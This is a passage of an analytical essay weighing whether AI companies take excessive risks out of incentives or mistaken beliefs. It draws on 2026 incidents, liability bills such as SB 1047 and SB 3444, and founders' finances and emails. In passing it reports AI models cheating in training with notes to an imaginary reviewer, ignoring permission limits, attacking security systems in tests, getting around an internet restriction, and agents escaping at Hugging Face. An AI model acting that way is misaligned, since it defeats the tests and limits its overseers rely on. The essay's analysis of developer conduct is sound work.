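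#### Precautions that nobody had demanded

Decisions made before the public incidents are more informative, because developers were under less outside pressure when they made them. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to cheat, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code, apparently to get a better score. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL training environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. Around the same time, according to Gizmodo, it announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

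These steps suggest that Anthropic's managers took evidence of danger seriously before the public knew of any accident. They also had commercial reasons, since customers don't want a model that cheats and stealing Mythos would have given a thief an extremely valuable product. Those reasons less easily explain why Anthropic declined to sell Mythos to the public, although it did supply the model to selected organisations.

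The same post also contains evidence of carelessness. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in use. The reviewers may have been rushed, which would fit the incentive diagnosis better. Or they may have grown used to warnings that turned out to be false, as NASA's engineers grew used to damaged seals, and that would fit the belief diagnosis better. The post doesn't give enough detail to distinguish between the two.

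#### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI gave up an important release because of a result that no outsider had seen, which is close to the ideal case for the view that mistaken beliefs explain excessive risk-taking.

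OpenAI had been much more confident shortly before. In *Path to Astra*, it called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, it had given models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took that chance in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If OpenAI expected the next version to behave at least as well, the new results must have surprised it.

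But the timing weakens the inference. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. Congress and the press were already watching. OpenAI could easily have foreseen that a bad internal test would hurt it in court if it released the model and something went wrong. An agent that ignores its limits is also a poor product. The decision does show that OpenAI's test results can stop a release, at least when they point to accidents that could happen soon. It is weaker evidence of whether the company would respond to a remote risk of extinction, which no test can show so plainly.

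People in the industry seem to expect worse accidents. PJ Media, relaying a report by Axios, says that many insiders anticipate a major event within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Several companies are reportedly rehearsing how to handle the political backlash. The insiders are anonymous, but if the report is accurate, they have not overlooked the danger. The incentive diagnosis would lead us to expect companies to plan for public anger about a disaster while building the technology that might cause it. However, sensible companies also plan for disasters they are trying hard to prevent.

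### Who should pay

We should expect a company that knows its product is dangerous to resist any liability it could actually be made to pay. A company that sincerely believes the risk is low should object much less, unless it distrusts the courts. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether a company objects to paying for harm or to how a court or official would decide whether it was at fault.

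California's 2024 bill SB 1047 drew both kinds of objection. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who broke its rules. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for changes. It objected to officials enforcing particular precautions before any harm had occurred, but proposed that companies be responsible for catastrophes they caused, with the quality of their safety plans counting as evidence of how careful they had been. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

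Meta complained that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with models that anyone could download and alter. This objection concerns how the law would assign fault, but accepting it would also spare Meta a great deal of money. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with the matter. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of its provisions in its letter. Musk, whose company xAI would probably have come under the law, said that California should probably pass it. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

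In 2025, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is so little for a leading AI company that the company's support for the law is almost no evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, was a better test because much more money was at stake. Wired reported in April that it would have shielded developers from liability even when their models contributed to a hundred or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion of property damage. The protection applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

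A liability shield against a possible $10 billion award is worth $100 million to a company if the chance of having to pay is 1%, but only $10,000 if the chance is one in a million. OpenAI's support for the bill therefore suggests that it did not think the chance was negligible. It may have been thinking mainly of mistaken verdicts, and it said that it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws. But the bill would also have excused companies from paying when they really had been negligent, so a fear of mistaken verdicts can't fully justify OpenAI's support.

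In November, Amodei (2026) clarified Anthropic's position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a federal law. He wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone.

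This commits Anthropic to a negligence standard, not to the strict liability that Weil wants. Anthropic accepts that courts may judge its conduct but has not offered to pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Most industries take the same position, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic believes.

### Money, departures and old emails

The finances of AI company heads don't perfectly fit the simplest incentive explanation, that they take excessive risks for money. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and Anthropic's other founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, so a founder with 1% of the company would still have about $1.9 billion after giving away 80% of that stake. People also want power, admiration and a place in history, which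 they can gain without owning shares.

Some employees have left AI companies despite expecting to lose equity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let departing staff keep their shares. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested. Both men were willing to give up money, so they probably meant what they said about the dangers of AI.

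The departures are harder to interpret as evidence about the companies. Jan Leike said on leaving OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which describes bad incentives. He was in a position to know, but he had also just lost an argument over resources. Umoh observes that the longer people take part in work they later call dangerous, the harder it is to separate principle from a wish for absolution.

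Some executives have prepared for disaster in their private lives. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. The dangers he mentioned included an engineered virus, a nuclear war and an attack by AI. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Both men had evidently thought about catastrophe. But Altman was preparing for several kinds of disaster, and a bunker is more useful against riots or foreign spies than against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone. Neither story shows how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

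Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, has produced more direct evidence. In May 2015, Altman wrote to him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the same reasoning as in the race models. Altman wrote it seven years before ChatGPT, in a private email that he had little reason to expect the public to read, so it is less likely that he invented the argument later to excuse a profitable business. However, he was trying to interest a rich man who was known to fear Google's work on AI.

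Other documents from OpenAI's founders show different motives. In 2016, Sutskever argued for eventually sharing less of the company's science, because openness might help someone unscrupulous to build an unsafe AI. In 2017, Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" One company can contain both real concern about the danger, as in Sutskever's argument, and an ordinary interest in getting rich, as in Brockman's diary.

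Outsiders could compare the estimates in Exxon's papers with what the company said in public and with what happened afterwards, but none of these papers contains such an estimate of the risk from a particular release. Lawyers for each side also chose these papers to win a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so they are a poor sample of what people at OpenAI thought about catastrophe.

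### Where the companies differ

Among the large American developers, Meta is probably the best candidate for a company that takes excessive risks because of mistaken beliefs. For years its most famous scientist dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction, and in September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. His view also suits Meta commercially. Meta was behind the leaders, so a slowdown might have kept it there, and strict liability would be a heavy burden for a company that gives some of its models away. Zuckerberg's confidence may therefore be motivated by Meta's interests. But he also said that Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. If so, Meta can respond to evidence about a particular system without sharing the general alarm about AI.

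Musk's conduct is harder to explain with either diagnosis. He supported SB 1047 and endorsed Amodei's essay, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

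OpenAI's lobbying about liability best fits the incentive explanation, while the cases where its own test results surprised it best fit the belief explanation. The secret message board is hard to explain as a calculated gamble because nobody at the company seems to have known about the risk.

Anthropic looks like the clearest case of a developer that sees the danger and carries on because of its rivals. Yet its strategy also depends on an optimistic belief. In his November essay, Amodei rejected the comparison with rolling dice, saying that the risks depend on how developers build AI and that with the right choices "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that he has to believe it because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz is describing a motivated belief, but it could still be true, and the precautions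 of February and April are some evidence that Anthropic tries to act on it. However, the company's checks missed the behaviour that came to light in July, so it had already been overconfident in its methods once.

Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". A developer that was building AI only because its rivals were could not make that promise, since they would continue if it stopped. Outsiders can hold Anthropic to the promise only if the company says in advance which test results would change its mind.
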